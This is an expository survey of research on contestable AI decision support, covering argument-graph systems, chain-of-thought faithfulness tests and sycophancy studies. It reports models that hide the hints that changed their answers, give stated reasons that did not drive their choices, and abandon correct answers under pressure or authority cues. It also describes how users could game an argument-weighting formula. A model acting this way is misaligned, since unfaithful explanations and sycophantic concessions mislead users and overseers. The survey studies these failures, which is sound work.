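Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, ran ArgLLM with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six collections of debates. The 2,186 yes-or-no questions were about how each debate turned out, such as whether a reply changed a forum user's mind or whether the petitioner won in the Supreme Court. ArgLLM scored 65.69 percent with one layer of arguments and 64.64 percent with two, while the plain model scored 74.38 percent. The test used the neutral version of ArgLLM, which was the weaker one in the original tests, so the gap of nearly nine points may overstate how much accuracy ArgLLM loses.

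Their own method, Qnt-Arg, scored 78.41 percent. It differs from ArgLLM in three main ways:

- The model writes arguments from the perspective of each person who spoke in the debate.
- It scores an argument's validity separately from its relevance to the claim.
- The claim's starting score comes from a *decision model*, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The change to speakers seems to matter most. With that change alone, the method scored 72.37 percent, nearly eight points above ArgLLM. The formula also helped. When Han and colleagues replaced it with a language model given the same graph and scores, accuracy fell to 75.07 percent.

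The decision model scored 76.99 percent on its own, however, so the arguments raised its score by only 1.42 points, or about 31 questions. They helped most when the model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80 percent, they corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

All three tests included a version with a neutral claim and one in which a model scored it:

| Accuracy (%) | Scoring model alone | Neutral claim | Model also scores claim |
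|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues, average | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| Ng and colleagues, average | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| Han and colleagues, Qnt-Arg | 77 | 75 | 78 |

In the first two tests, most of the accuracy came from the model's own view of the claim. Qnt-Arg's result is more encouraging, because with a neutral claim it still slightly outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that wrote and scored its arguments. So a system can be contestable without losing accuracy, at least when people have already debated the question and the system can build on what they said.

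The starting score also affects how easily a user can change the answer. Under DF-QuAD, a neutral claim fails as soon as its attackers outweigh its supporters, but a claim that starts at 0.9 fails only when they do so by more than 0.44. A high starting score therefore makes the answer harder to overturn, even when the objection is sound.

### Arguments taken from documents

A system can take arguments from documents instead of having the model write them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) retrieves passages about a claim and has a language model label each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The model also marks which passages support or contradict each other. The claim and all the passages start with a score of 0.5, and *ArgRAG* uses the quadratic energy rule to calculate the result.

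A user can dispute a passage's score or its label. In one example, the system accepts a claim that two passages support and one contradicts. A user changes one supporting passage's score to 0.1 because they distrust the study behind it, and changes the contradicting passage's score to 0.9 because they think well of its study. The claim's strength drops to 0.46, and the system rejects it.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on claims about public health and claims by US presidential candidates. On the health claims, GPT-4.1 mini got 84 percent right without documents. Giving it ten passages and asking for an answer reduced this to 67 percent, since many of the passages were misleading or irrelevant. With the same number of passages, ArgRAG got 90 percent right. It also beat GPT-4.1 mini without documents in every other setting they tried.

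Han and colleagues got the opposite result. On three other fact-checking datasets, ArgRAG scored 3 to 16 points below a model that simply read the passages and answered. ArgRAG improved when a model scored the passages, instead of all of them starting at 0.5, but it still did worse than simple reading. The two results may be compatible. In the earlier test, simply reading the documents lowered scores sharply, so ArgRAG had more room to improve them. Reading the passages never lowered the newer model's scores by much, and on one dataset it raised them by 10 points.

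Han and colleagues designed a method for retrieved documents that beat plain reading in all six of their comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It works out which passages survive attacks from more credible ones, then gives the language model all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of survivors. The model makes the final decision and may ignore any of this, so a user who corrects the graph has no guarantee that the answer will reflect the correction. The method gains its accuracy by giving up that guarantee, which is what makes ArgRAG contestable. ArgRAG has a smaller gap in contestability. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system asks the model directly for an answer, and the user has no arguments to dispute.

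### ArgEval: shared arguments for every patient

Corrections in ArgRAG, as in ArgLLM, are only local. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, builds its graphs once and reuses them. Its designers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and lists the treatments. It found 179, and the researchers kept nine common ones.
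2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, scores them, and attaches a condition to each. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient's performance status, a measure of how well someone manages daily life, is below 50 out of 100.
3. For each patient, the model extracts the facts that these conditions mention from a short description. A program then removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD calculates a score for each treatment.

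An oncologist named four characteristics that affect treatment: age, performance status, tumour location and a chemical marker in the tumour. The researchers added the patient's sex, which should make no difference. Combining every value of these five characteristics gave 360 patients, and pairing each patient with each of nine treatments gave 3,240 pairs. An algorithm labelled each pair "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", using rules that the oncologist had helped write and had reviewed.

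The main measure was the *label match rate*, the share of scores that fit their label. A score from 0.5 to 1 fits "recommended", 0 to 0.5 fits "not recommended", and 0.25 to 0.75 fits "maybe recommended". The ranges overlap deliberately because doctors are often unsure, but this makes the measure lenient.

The researchers tested eight variants of ArgEval with each of two small open-weight models. With gpt-oss-20b, the variants' match rates ranged from 0.4432 to 0.8485, while the plain model, also given the guideline text, reached 0.8775. With Qwen3-30B, they ranged from 0.6284 to 0.8818, against 0.8630 for the plain model. The best variant, which used Qwen3-30B, slightly beat both plain models, but a hospital could easily have picked a much worse one. The range is probably wide because a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient.

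Scoring the root of the graph helped in the claim tests but lowered the match rate in every variant here. ArgLLM's model scores a claim using the whole case, whereas ArgEval's model scores a treatment before it is given any patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient.

Even the ArgEval variants that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the plain models did, because once the graphs exist, the model only has to extract facts.

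### One correction, 360 patients

To test contestation, the researchers deliberately chose a variant with moderate performance (0.8009) and looked at one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable chemotherapy drug.

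The graph for the longer course had four supporting arguments and two attacking ones. The attacking arguments were correct that the shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but they were outweighed by the supporting arguments, which were that the longer course suits patients with good performance status. The researchers raised the attacking arguments' scores a little and lowered the supporting arguments' scores until the longer course's score fell just below 0.5.

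The graph already contained the right objections to surgery, but the language model had not inferred that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers therefore left the arguments unchanged and clarified the descriptions of two of the facts that the model extracts.

After these two changes, the match rate across all 360 patients rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, or about 251 more correct labels out of 3,240. That is a large gain from a single case. ArgEval also moved ahead of the plain model, which scored 0.8775, but only by about three labels, and another run could easily reverse that lead.

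The researchers knew the right answers when they made the corrections, so they could see which recommendations were wrong and adjust the scores until the errors disappeared. A doctor using the system would not have those answers to check against. The test therefore shows that a good correction can spread to other patients, but it doesn't measure how often doctors would make one.

Much of the gain may also have come from the repair that clarified descriptions, which is a useful kind of contestation but disputes no argument. A third of the patients (120) had tumours in the thalamus. If the model had misread all of these cases, clarifying the descriptions could have corrected up to 120 labels for surgery alone. The researchers report only the combined effect of the two repairs.

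The evaluation included the patient whose case prompted the changes, but this matters little by itself because one patient accounts for only nine labels. The similarity between patients is a bigger concern. Each is a combination of the same few values, and each matches another patient in everything but sex, so a correction that works for one is bound to work for many others. Real patients also differ in their other illnesses, earlier treatments and preferences, so a correction might apply to fewer of them, or be applied to some for whom it is wrong.

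The researchers also did not try an unsound correction. For example, someone who started with the improved system and mistakenly reversed the two changes would lose all 251 labels again.

### Who may change a shared argument

Correcting a fact about one patient affects nobody else, so there is little reason to restrict it. Changing the score of a shared argument can affect other patients. For example, the doctor of an 85-year-old can see that the longer course of radiotherapy is wrong for this patient. But lowering the scores of the arguments for it also weakens the case for giving it to younger patients with good performance status, and the doctor wouldn't see that effect in their own case. Raising the scores of the arguments about age is safer, because those arguments only apply to elderly patients. Adding a new argument with a narrow condition might be safer still.

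People may also want a change for bad reasons. If a bank let loan applicants edit its shared graph, they would have a motive to weaken the arguments against lending to people like them. A loan officer with a sales target might weaken those arguments too.

A hospital could sensibly let the doctor change the recommendation for the current patient immediately, and have whoever is responsible for its treatment policy review the proposed change to the shared graph. ArgEval would make that review easier because a program could apply the new scores to the stored facts of earlier patients, without using the language model again, and list every recommendation that would change. The reviewer could then check the list for patients whose recommendations should not change. A reworded description, like the one that fixed the surgery recommendation, would take longer to check because the model would have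 to reread the cases.

Until the reviewer acts, though, later patients receive a recommendation that a doctor has already objected to, perhaps rightly. If the reviewer never acts, corrections stay local and the system loses its main advantage over ArgLLM. Showing pending objections next to the recommendations they concern would at least warn the next doctor.

### Film recommendations and the user's own taste

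Authority is hardly an issue when a correction affects only the person who makes it. *Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, 2018) presents a film recommender of this kind, which treats a film's actors, directors and genres as arguments for or against it. For example, if a user has liked other films with Audrey Hepburn, her presence supports *Breakfast at Tiffany's*.

They tested the system's rating predictions on 528 films from Netflix, counting a prediction as correct if it was within one star. It got 93 to 95 percent right, against 83 to 88 percent for six standard methods. The advantage disappeared in 2020, when Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues retested the method with a different division of the data in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*. The original method got 77 percent right, their revised method 86 percent, and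 the best standard method 88 percent. On two other film datasets, the revised method was 3 and 5 points behind the best standard method, so the loss of accuracy was again small.

The revised system lets a user ask why it recommended a film and dispute the answer. It might explain that it recommended *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because of its actors, since her rating of *My Fair Lady* suggested that she likes Audrey Hepburn. She can answer that she doesn't like Hepburn, that she didn't like *My Fair Lady* after all, or that she doesn't care who is in a film. Rago and colleagues prove that lowering her rating of Hepburn lowers the predicted rating of every Hepburn film she hasn't rated. The correction applies across her own recommendations but not to other users'.

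A correction can change the system's predictions in the way the user intended and still make its recommendations worse. The 2018 paper acknowledges that if a user says directors don't matter to her, the system may also lower its predictions for films she would have loved. Neither paper measured whether feedback made the recommendations more accurate. Rago and colleagues left this for later because it would have needed a large and complex study.

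A preliminary study included 75 online workers, 51 of whom disagreed with a recommendation and saw explanations of it. Significantly more of these users could then identify the correct description of how the system worked. Their trust in the system also rose, although they had all just seen it get something wrong and nobody had checked whether it was improving. A company could easily mistake that increase in trust for evidence that contestation works.

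### What the tests leave to real users

Researchers could use benchmarks to test the third of the four conditions directly, without human participants. They would take cases with known answers, add equal numbers of sound and unsound objections, and count how many of each change the result. None of these papers did this. Freedman and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues illustrate contestation with individual examples, and the ArgEval test used one set of corrections, all of them sound.

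But benchmarks cannot show which arguments people would choose to dispute. That matters a great deal, because a less accurate system can overtake a more accurate one if its users correct enough mistakes. In the debate tests, ArgLLM was wrong on 34.31 percent of the questions and was 8.69 points behind the plain model. To catch up, its users would have to correct a quarter of its errors without spoiling a single right answer. If they also overturned 5 percent of the right answers, they would have to correct 35 percent of the errors. (The comparison flatters ArgLLM, since people can catch some of a plain model's mistakes too.)

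It is uncertain whether people can do this. In the ArgEval test, the graph for the longer course of radiotherapy alone contained six arguments, all plausible, and the error was in their relative scores. There were eight other treatments to check. The error about surgery was even harder to find, because the arguments that should have counted against it were missing from the patient's graph. A doctor would have had to notice that they were missing, under time pressure and without a list of the right answers.

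## How language models respond when a user disputes their reasons

People can contest a recommendation without an argument graph by arguing with a chatbot. For example, a loan officer might ask a chatbot why it advised refusing an applicant, and be told that the applicant's career break counted against her. The officer replies that the break was parental leave, and the chatbot then advises lending. It may have changed its advice because the objection was good, but it might have done so whatever the officer said. The career break may also have had nothing to do with the original advice. Researchers test for these two failures separately.

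### Did the stated reason produce the answer?

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so reading the explanation won't show whether it is faithful. The standard test plants an influence on the answer and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option. The prompt might say, for example, that a Stanford professor believes that option is right.
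3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint on two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no more reliable than a short one.

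Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this test, partly because the hints were more explicit, and classifying the same cases another way raised the overall rate to 83 percent.

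A keyword search found signs of the hint in the models' reasoning about 88 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 29 percent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A bank's customers would normally see only the final answer, so they could dispute every reason in it without disputing the one that mattered.

Planted hints are artificial, but an assistant that searches a loan officer's emails may come across real ones. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, gave 15 open-weight models information about someone's preferences and then asked for advice. In one scenario, the models were given the person's politics and asked how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. When the advice followed the person's preference, every model was less likely to record a decision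 to tailor it if the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it came from the user's message. The models were also less open about preferences they had to infer. Instructing them to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four.

### Changing the facts of the case

As models improve, fewer may fall for planted hints, and the hint test would then say little about their explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

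$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 30 percent of the errors.

A test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases used other language models as the observers. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the observers' errors. They also worked better than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own criteria. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident.

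But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A user who disputed the principle would have been disputing a reason that hadn't determined the model's choice.

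*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, but that one way of prompting made explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful. A company that chose its prompts by asking customers which explanations they liked could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

A refused applicant would supply whatever the model said was missing, and *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In one example, a model rejected a film as the answer to a question because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change the model's answer.

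The results were mixed. In one group of three small models choosing among four options, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not reliable in a second group of models, or when the first group had six options. In a pilot test, about a third of the specific complaints were about facts already in the profile. An applicant might therefore send in a payslip reported as missing and find that it makes no difference, or that the bank already had it.

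### Why a concession may mean nothing

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) gave an early demonstration using incorrect sums. Nearly all the models rejected these sums, but tended to accept them when the user claimed they were correct.

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives way to 60 percent of all objections, whether or not they are sound. Of 200 objections, 50 are sound, meaning that the recommendation was wrong, and 150 are unsound. The chatbot accepts 30 of the sound objections and 90 of the unsound ones. A quarter of the accepted objections are sound, and so are a quarter of the rejected ones, so a loan officer can't use the chatbot's decision to judge whether an objection is sound. The number of wrong recommendations also rises from 50 to 110, because the chatbot corrects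 30 and wrongly changes 90.

In general, if a model accepts a share $c$ of sound objections and a share $k$ of unsound ones, then

$$\text{odds that an accepted objection is sound} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{c}{k}$$

For the imaginary chatbot, $c/k$ is 1, so the odds don't change. A test that counts only how often a model gives way can't distinguish this chatbot from a useful one, so researchers need to measure both rates.

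### Sound and unsound objections compared

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, which are well behind current ones. They found multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then presented one model's answer to the other as a user's objection. Whenever the model being challenged was wrong, they chose a correct objection. The unsound objections were mistakes that other models had actually made, so they imitate ordinary users more fairly than arguments designed to deceive.

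When the objection included the other model's full reasoning, the models corrected 66 percent of their wrong answers but abandoned 45 percent of their right ones. When it was a formal request to assess the other model's answer, without the reasoning, they corrected 32 percent and abandoned 16 percent. Tone mattered more than argument, since the plain assertion "The answer should be C" led them to abandon 76 percent of their right answers without giving any reasoning.

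*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions it answered correctly only some of the time. A note attributed to "another participant" named either the right answer or a wrong one. Some notes added an argument, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the false arguments to be as persuasive as possible. Given only the question and the note, the model abandoned 40 percent of its right answers after false arguments and corrected 95 percent of its wrong answers after true arguments.

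The results changed when the conversation also included the model's own earlier reasoning, as it would when a user disputes the model's stated reasons. False arguments then led the model to abandon 21 percent of its right answers, and true ones led it to correct 71 percent of its wrong answers. Notes without an argument had little effect, overturning 2 percent of the right answers and correcting 23 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 9 percent corrected with no note at all.

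The table applies these rates to the imaginary bank, where a quarter of all objections are sound. The two real tests used different questions, so comparisons are safest within each test.

| Objection | Sound ones accepted (%) | Unsound ones accepted (%) | Share of accepted objections that are sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary chatbot | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Eight models: "The answer should be C" | 93 | 76 | 29 |
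| Eight models: full argument | 66 | 45 | 33 |
| Eight models: answer only, formal wording | 32 | 16 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: full argument, own reasoning absent | 95 | 40 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: full argument, own reasoning present | 71 | 21 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: answer only, own reasoning present | 23 | 2 | 80 |

The real models do better than drawing lots, though in most rows fewer than half of the accepted objections would be sound. The model in the last row looks best, but it would also reject three-quarters of the people with sound objections. Of the two rows where Qwen's own reasoning is present, the one with arguments seems better for applicants, because giving a true argument raises their chance of a correction from 23 to 71 percent. This somewhat supports having people object to specific reasons, but a skilful false argument also succeeds about ten times as often as a bare false claim.

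Models are also more likely to accept a false argument when it comes from someone with status or is worded confidently. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed, its error rate rose by about 25 points when a false argument was credited to a professor or the session organiser instead of another participant, and by 27 points when the wording was confident instead of hesitant. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models a wrong answer attributed to a "verified source". Seven of them abandoned between 45 and 88 percent of their correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its answers. An applicant with a false but official-looking letter might therefore do better than one who hesitantly gives a true account of her parental leave.

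### "Are you sure?"

Some users object without giving a reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that the result depended on how much they could write in reply. When limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent, which raised its accuracy from 66 to about 72 percent. It apparently used the extra space to work through the question again.

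Whether such a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If every answer is challenged, accuracy rises only when it starts below

$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

which is 76 percent for the longer replies. A model with the same two rates that started at 90 percent accuracy would lose about 8 points, because it has many more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. The better a bank's recommendations are, the more selective its chatbot has to be.

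Reconsidering may not help when the model doesn't know a fact, such as an applicant's reason for taking leave, because it can't work that out the way it can redo a calculation. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that challenges containing no new information led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones.

How a user phrases an objection can change which model looks most sycophantic. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on short moral dilemmas, with users who either stated the opposite view or only questioned the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view than when the user simply asked again, but only 5 points more often when the user questioned the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were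 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of objection affected Opus 5.

Huang and Zhang did not score these verdicts as right or wrong, so Opus 5's firmness could be good judgement or stubbornness. They did score the answers to arithmetic questions, where one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. On the dilemmas, the effects were about 40 points larger where a model's answers had been divided beforehand. A bank's chatbot is therefore likely to be least steady on borderline applications, where slight pressure can decide the outcome.

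Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that models were 14 to 50 points more likely to follow a user who disputed their answer if the user also named an alternative. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so any objection to a refusal effectively names approval as the alternative.

### Letting a fixed rule compute the result

One remedy is to stop the language model from deciding the answer. ArgLLM does this by calculating the answer from the arguments' scores. Faithful CoT, a method that Young describes, has a model translate a question into code, which a program then runs to get the answer. But many questions are too open-ended to translate into code.

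A fixed rule ensures that the stated reasons produce the result, but it doesn't prevent sycophancy if a language model scores the applicant's new argument. A confident tone or an impressive title could still raise the score. These would directly affect one number instead of the whole recommendation, which gives a reviewer something specific to check. The benchmark tests of ArgLLM don't show how well its scores resist this influence.

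### Giving the objection to a separate judge

Kim and Khashabi also presented the dispute outside the conversation, showing each model the question, its original answer and the opposing answer side by side and asking which was more accurate. On average, the models then abandoned 31 percent of their right answers, down from 45 percent in conversation, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong ones, 56 percent instead of 66 percent. At the imaginary bank, this would modestly raise the share of accepted objections that are sound, from 33 to 37 percent. One of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, became more likely to accept the opposing answer.

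In this test, the same model gave the original answer and judged the objection. A different judge might do better, but the test did not include one. Removing the objector's title and confident phrasing before the judge sees the objection would probably help, given how much both affected Qwen3.5-27B.

Presenting evidence without attributing it to the user may also help people whose objections are sound. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models evidence that their answers were wrong. The models corrected between 54 and 64 percent of their wrong answers when the evidence appeared as a reference note, but between 40 and 56 percent when the same evidence appeared as the user's own claim. However, a judge that trusts anything labelled as a reference would be easy to fool.

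### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can also train a model to keep its correct answers when users push back, but this may make it ignore good objections as well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is an excess of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. They found that some of the same internal components support both sycophancy and this ability.

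Ma and colleagues trained models to keep correct answers under pressure, then tested whether the models still accepted evidence when they were wrong. After training, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned on a fact-checking dataset fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown the evidence as a reference note also fell, by 54 points. This trade-off did not appear on questions about little-known people and things, where the same kind of training improved both. Training for both aims together worked better, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

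Adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs has the same problem. Lee found a setting that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers when it had to reply without reasoning, but the setting also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 14 to 2 percent. Simply telling the model to keep its answer unless it had a reason to change made no measurable difference.

Kumar and Chopra had more success reducing models' agreement with "verified sources" that were wrong. Removing the internal signal associated with a source's authority reduced this agreement by tens of percentage points in four of five model families. They detected no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests, but those tests contain no objections, so a bank would still need to check whether the altered model accepts a genuine letter from an applicant's employer.

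## Experiments in which people dispute or check parts of the reasoning

The benchmark tests did not show whether people who don't already know the right answers can find the faulty parts of an AI's reasoning. A few experiments have examined this directly. Some participants argued with an AI about individual factors, some looked for a faulty step in displayed reasoning or edited it, and others read a debate in which two AIs attacked each other's arguments.

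### Deliberative AI

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system called Deliberative AI, in which a person and an AI discuss a decision one factor at a time. Their experiment used applications to graduate school at a US university. Each profile gave details such as the applicant's grades, test scores, country and the strength of the recommendation letters. A decision went like this:

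1. The participant set a slider for each factor, showing how far it raised or lowered the applicant's chance of admission. The sliders added up to an overall prediction.
2. The system then revealed its own ratings of the same factors, and its own overall prediction.
3. It pointed out where the two sets of ratings differed most and invited the participant to defend a rating or question one of the AI's.
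4. After each exchange, the AI could adjust its rating of that factor, which changed its overall prediction. The participant could adjust theirs at any time.
5. The participant made the final decision.

A simple linear model, trained on invented applicant profiles, produced the ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, generated the conversation, using statistics that a program looked up in those profiles. If a participant said that a grade average of 3.16 wasn't bad, for example, the program could look up how many applicants had a higher one.

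This arrangement keeps the language model from deciding by itself how far to give way, which limits the damage that sycophancy can do. But the language model does mark the participant's argument, on nine criteria that include relevance, evidence and logic. The average becomes an argument strength $S$ between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula then sets the AI's new rating:

$$\text{new rating} = \frac{(1-U)\times \text{AI's rating} + S\times \text{person's rating}}{(1-U)+S}$$

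Here $U$ is the AI's uncertainty about its prediction, also between 0 and 1. The result is a weighted average in which the AI's rating counts for more when $U$ is low, and the person's rating counts for more when the argument is strong.

Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 30 points, while the participant thinks they lower it by 10. If the AI's uncertainty is 0.4, its rating has a weight of 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. If the participant's argument also has a strength of 0.6, the two ratings count equally and the AI moves to the midpoint, +10. A perfect argument, with a strength of 1, would move the AI from +30 to +5. Even a very weak one, with a strength of 0.1, would move it to about +24.

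Like the argument graph rules, this formula ensures that an objection never backfires, but it cannot distinguish sound objections from unsound ones. Any argument that scores above zero moves the AI somewhat. Participants could also move the AI further without arguing any better. If the system kept scoring the same weak argument at 0.1, repeating it five times would move the AI to about +8, further than the much better argument did in one attempt. Participants could also exaggerate their position. Someone who really believes −10 could claim −50, and with the original argument strength of 0.6 the AI would settle on exactly −10.

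An average is a sensible compromise when two people estimate the same quantity, such as how much a good recommendation letter helps, but it makes less sense when one side objects on principle. The linear model had learned a bias from its training data, adding 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracting 4 for applicants from Asia. With the same uncertainty and argument strength, someone who thinks nationality should count for nothing would only get the AI to halve the American bonus, to 5.5 points.

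### What happened in the admissions experiment

The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had at some point been admitted to a US graduate programme. Each judged four applicants. Forty-eight used Deliberative AI, 54 worked without AI, and 51 used an ordinary explainable system, which showed its recommendation and how much each factor had contributed but did not discuss them. Like the Deliberative AI group, this last group had to make a prediction before seeing the AI's, so having to think first would not by itself explain a difference between the two.

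| | Deliberative AI | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 47% | 65% |
| Refused the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per applicant | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The difference in under-reliance was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. People with ordinary explanations followed 71 percent of the AI's right recommendations and 65 percent of its wrong ones, so whether they agreed with the AI depended very little on whether it was right. People using Deliberative AI followed 68 percent of the right recommendations and 47 percent of the wrong ones. They were noticeably better at telling the two apart, and did not just reject more of both.

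The conversations were short, typically two rounds of messages per applicant. Participants typically discussed two factors, although the system had usually pointed out only one disagreement. In about a third of the conversations, they questioned or doubted what the AI told them. Participants ended up trusting their AI less than the other group trusted its AI (4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), which was reasonable given how often their AI was wrong.

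The nationality bias is the closest thing in the experiment to a known false premise. Fifteen of the 48 participants noticed it. One asked, "Why does their country matter?" The other 33 apparently let it pass, even though the interface had a separate slider for country beside the AI's rating. Ma and colleagues do not report how many people in the ordinary-explanation group noticed the bias, so it is unclear whether discussion helped people find it.

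Fifteen objections would be enough if someone collected them and repaired the model, since the bias affects every applicant. But Deliberative AI adjusted only its rating for the applicant under discussion. It left the underlying model unchanged and applied the same penalty to the next Asian applicant. Even so, five participants said that the AI was learning from the discussion.

Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI had updated its ratings, and eleven thought it changed them too much. One wondered whether it had really responded to what he said or "was programmed to do so in response to my judgments". It did both, since the formula uses the person's rating as well as the strength of the argument. Showing participants the formula, or just the score their argument received, would have made this clear, but it would also have shown them how to manipulate the system.

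### Would it help with a better AI?

The AI in this experiment was right only about half the time because the researchers deliberately chose cases that were difficult for both sides. On its full test set, the same model was right 80 percent of the time.

The reliance figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better AI. If the AI is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-\text{under-reliance}) + (1-p)(1-\text{over-reliance})$$

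With $p = 0.5$, this gives 60.5 percent for Deliberative AI and 53 percent for ordinary explanations, close to what the experiment found. The table shows the results for higher values of $p$, assuming that the rates at which people follow right and wrong recommendations don't change.

| AI's own accuracy | Deliberative AI | Ordinary explanations | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 53.0% | 50% |
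| 80% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 90% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the AI is 80 percent accurate and reverses at about 86 percent. At that accuracy, both groups would do far better by always following the AI. Real users would probably adapt to a better AI, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show how much the main result depends on the AI being no better than chance. With such an AI, many recommendations are wrong and users lose little by rejecting its advice.

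Deliberative AI users tended to be more accurate than people who had no AI, but the difference was not significant. After seeing the AI's prediction, the typical Deliberative AI user moved only 8.5 percent of the way towards it, while people with ordinary explanations moved 54 percent of the way. So the discussion may only have protected people from the AI's poor advice, just as ignoring the AI would have, without improving their judgement of applicants.

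Deliberative AI users spent about seven times as long on each applicant as people given ordinary explanations. They also received information that the others lacked, such as how an applicant's grades compared with everyone else's. Either difference could explain part of the gain, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which component of the system helped. A more informative comparison group would have received the same statistics and had to spend four minutes on each applicant, but without arguing with the AI.

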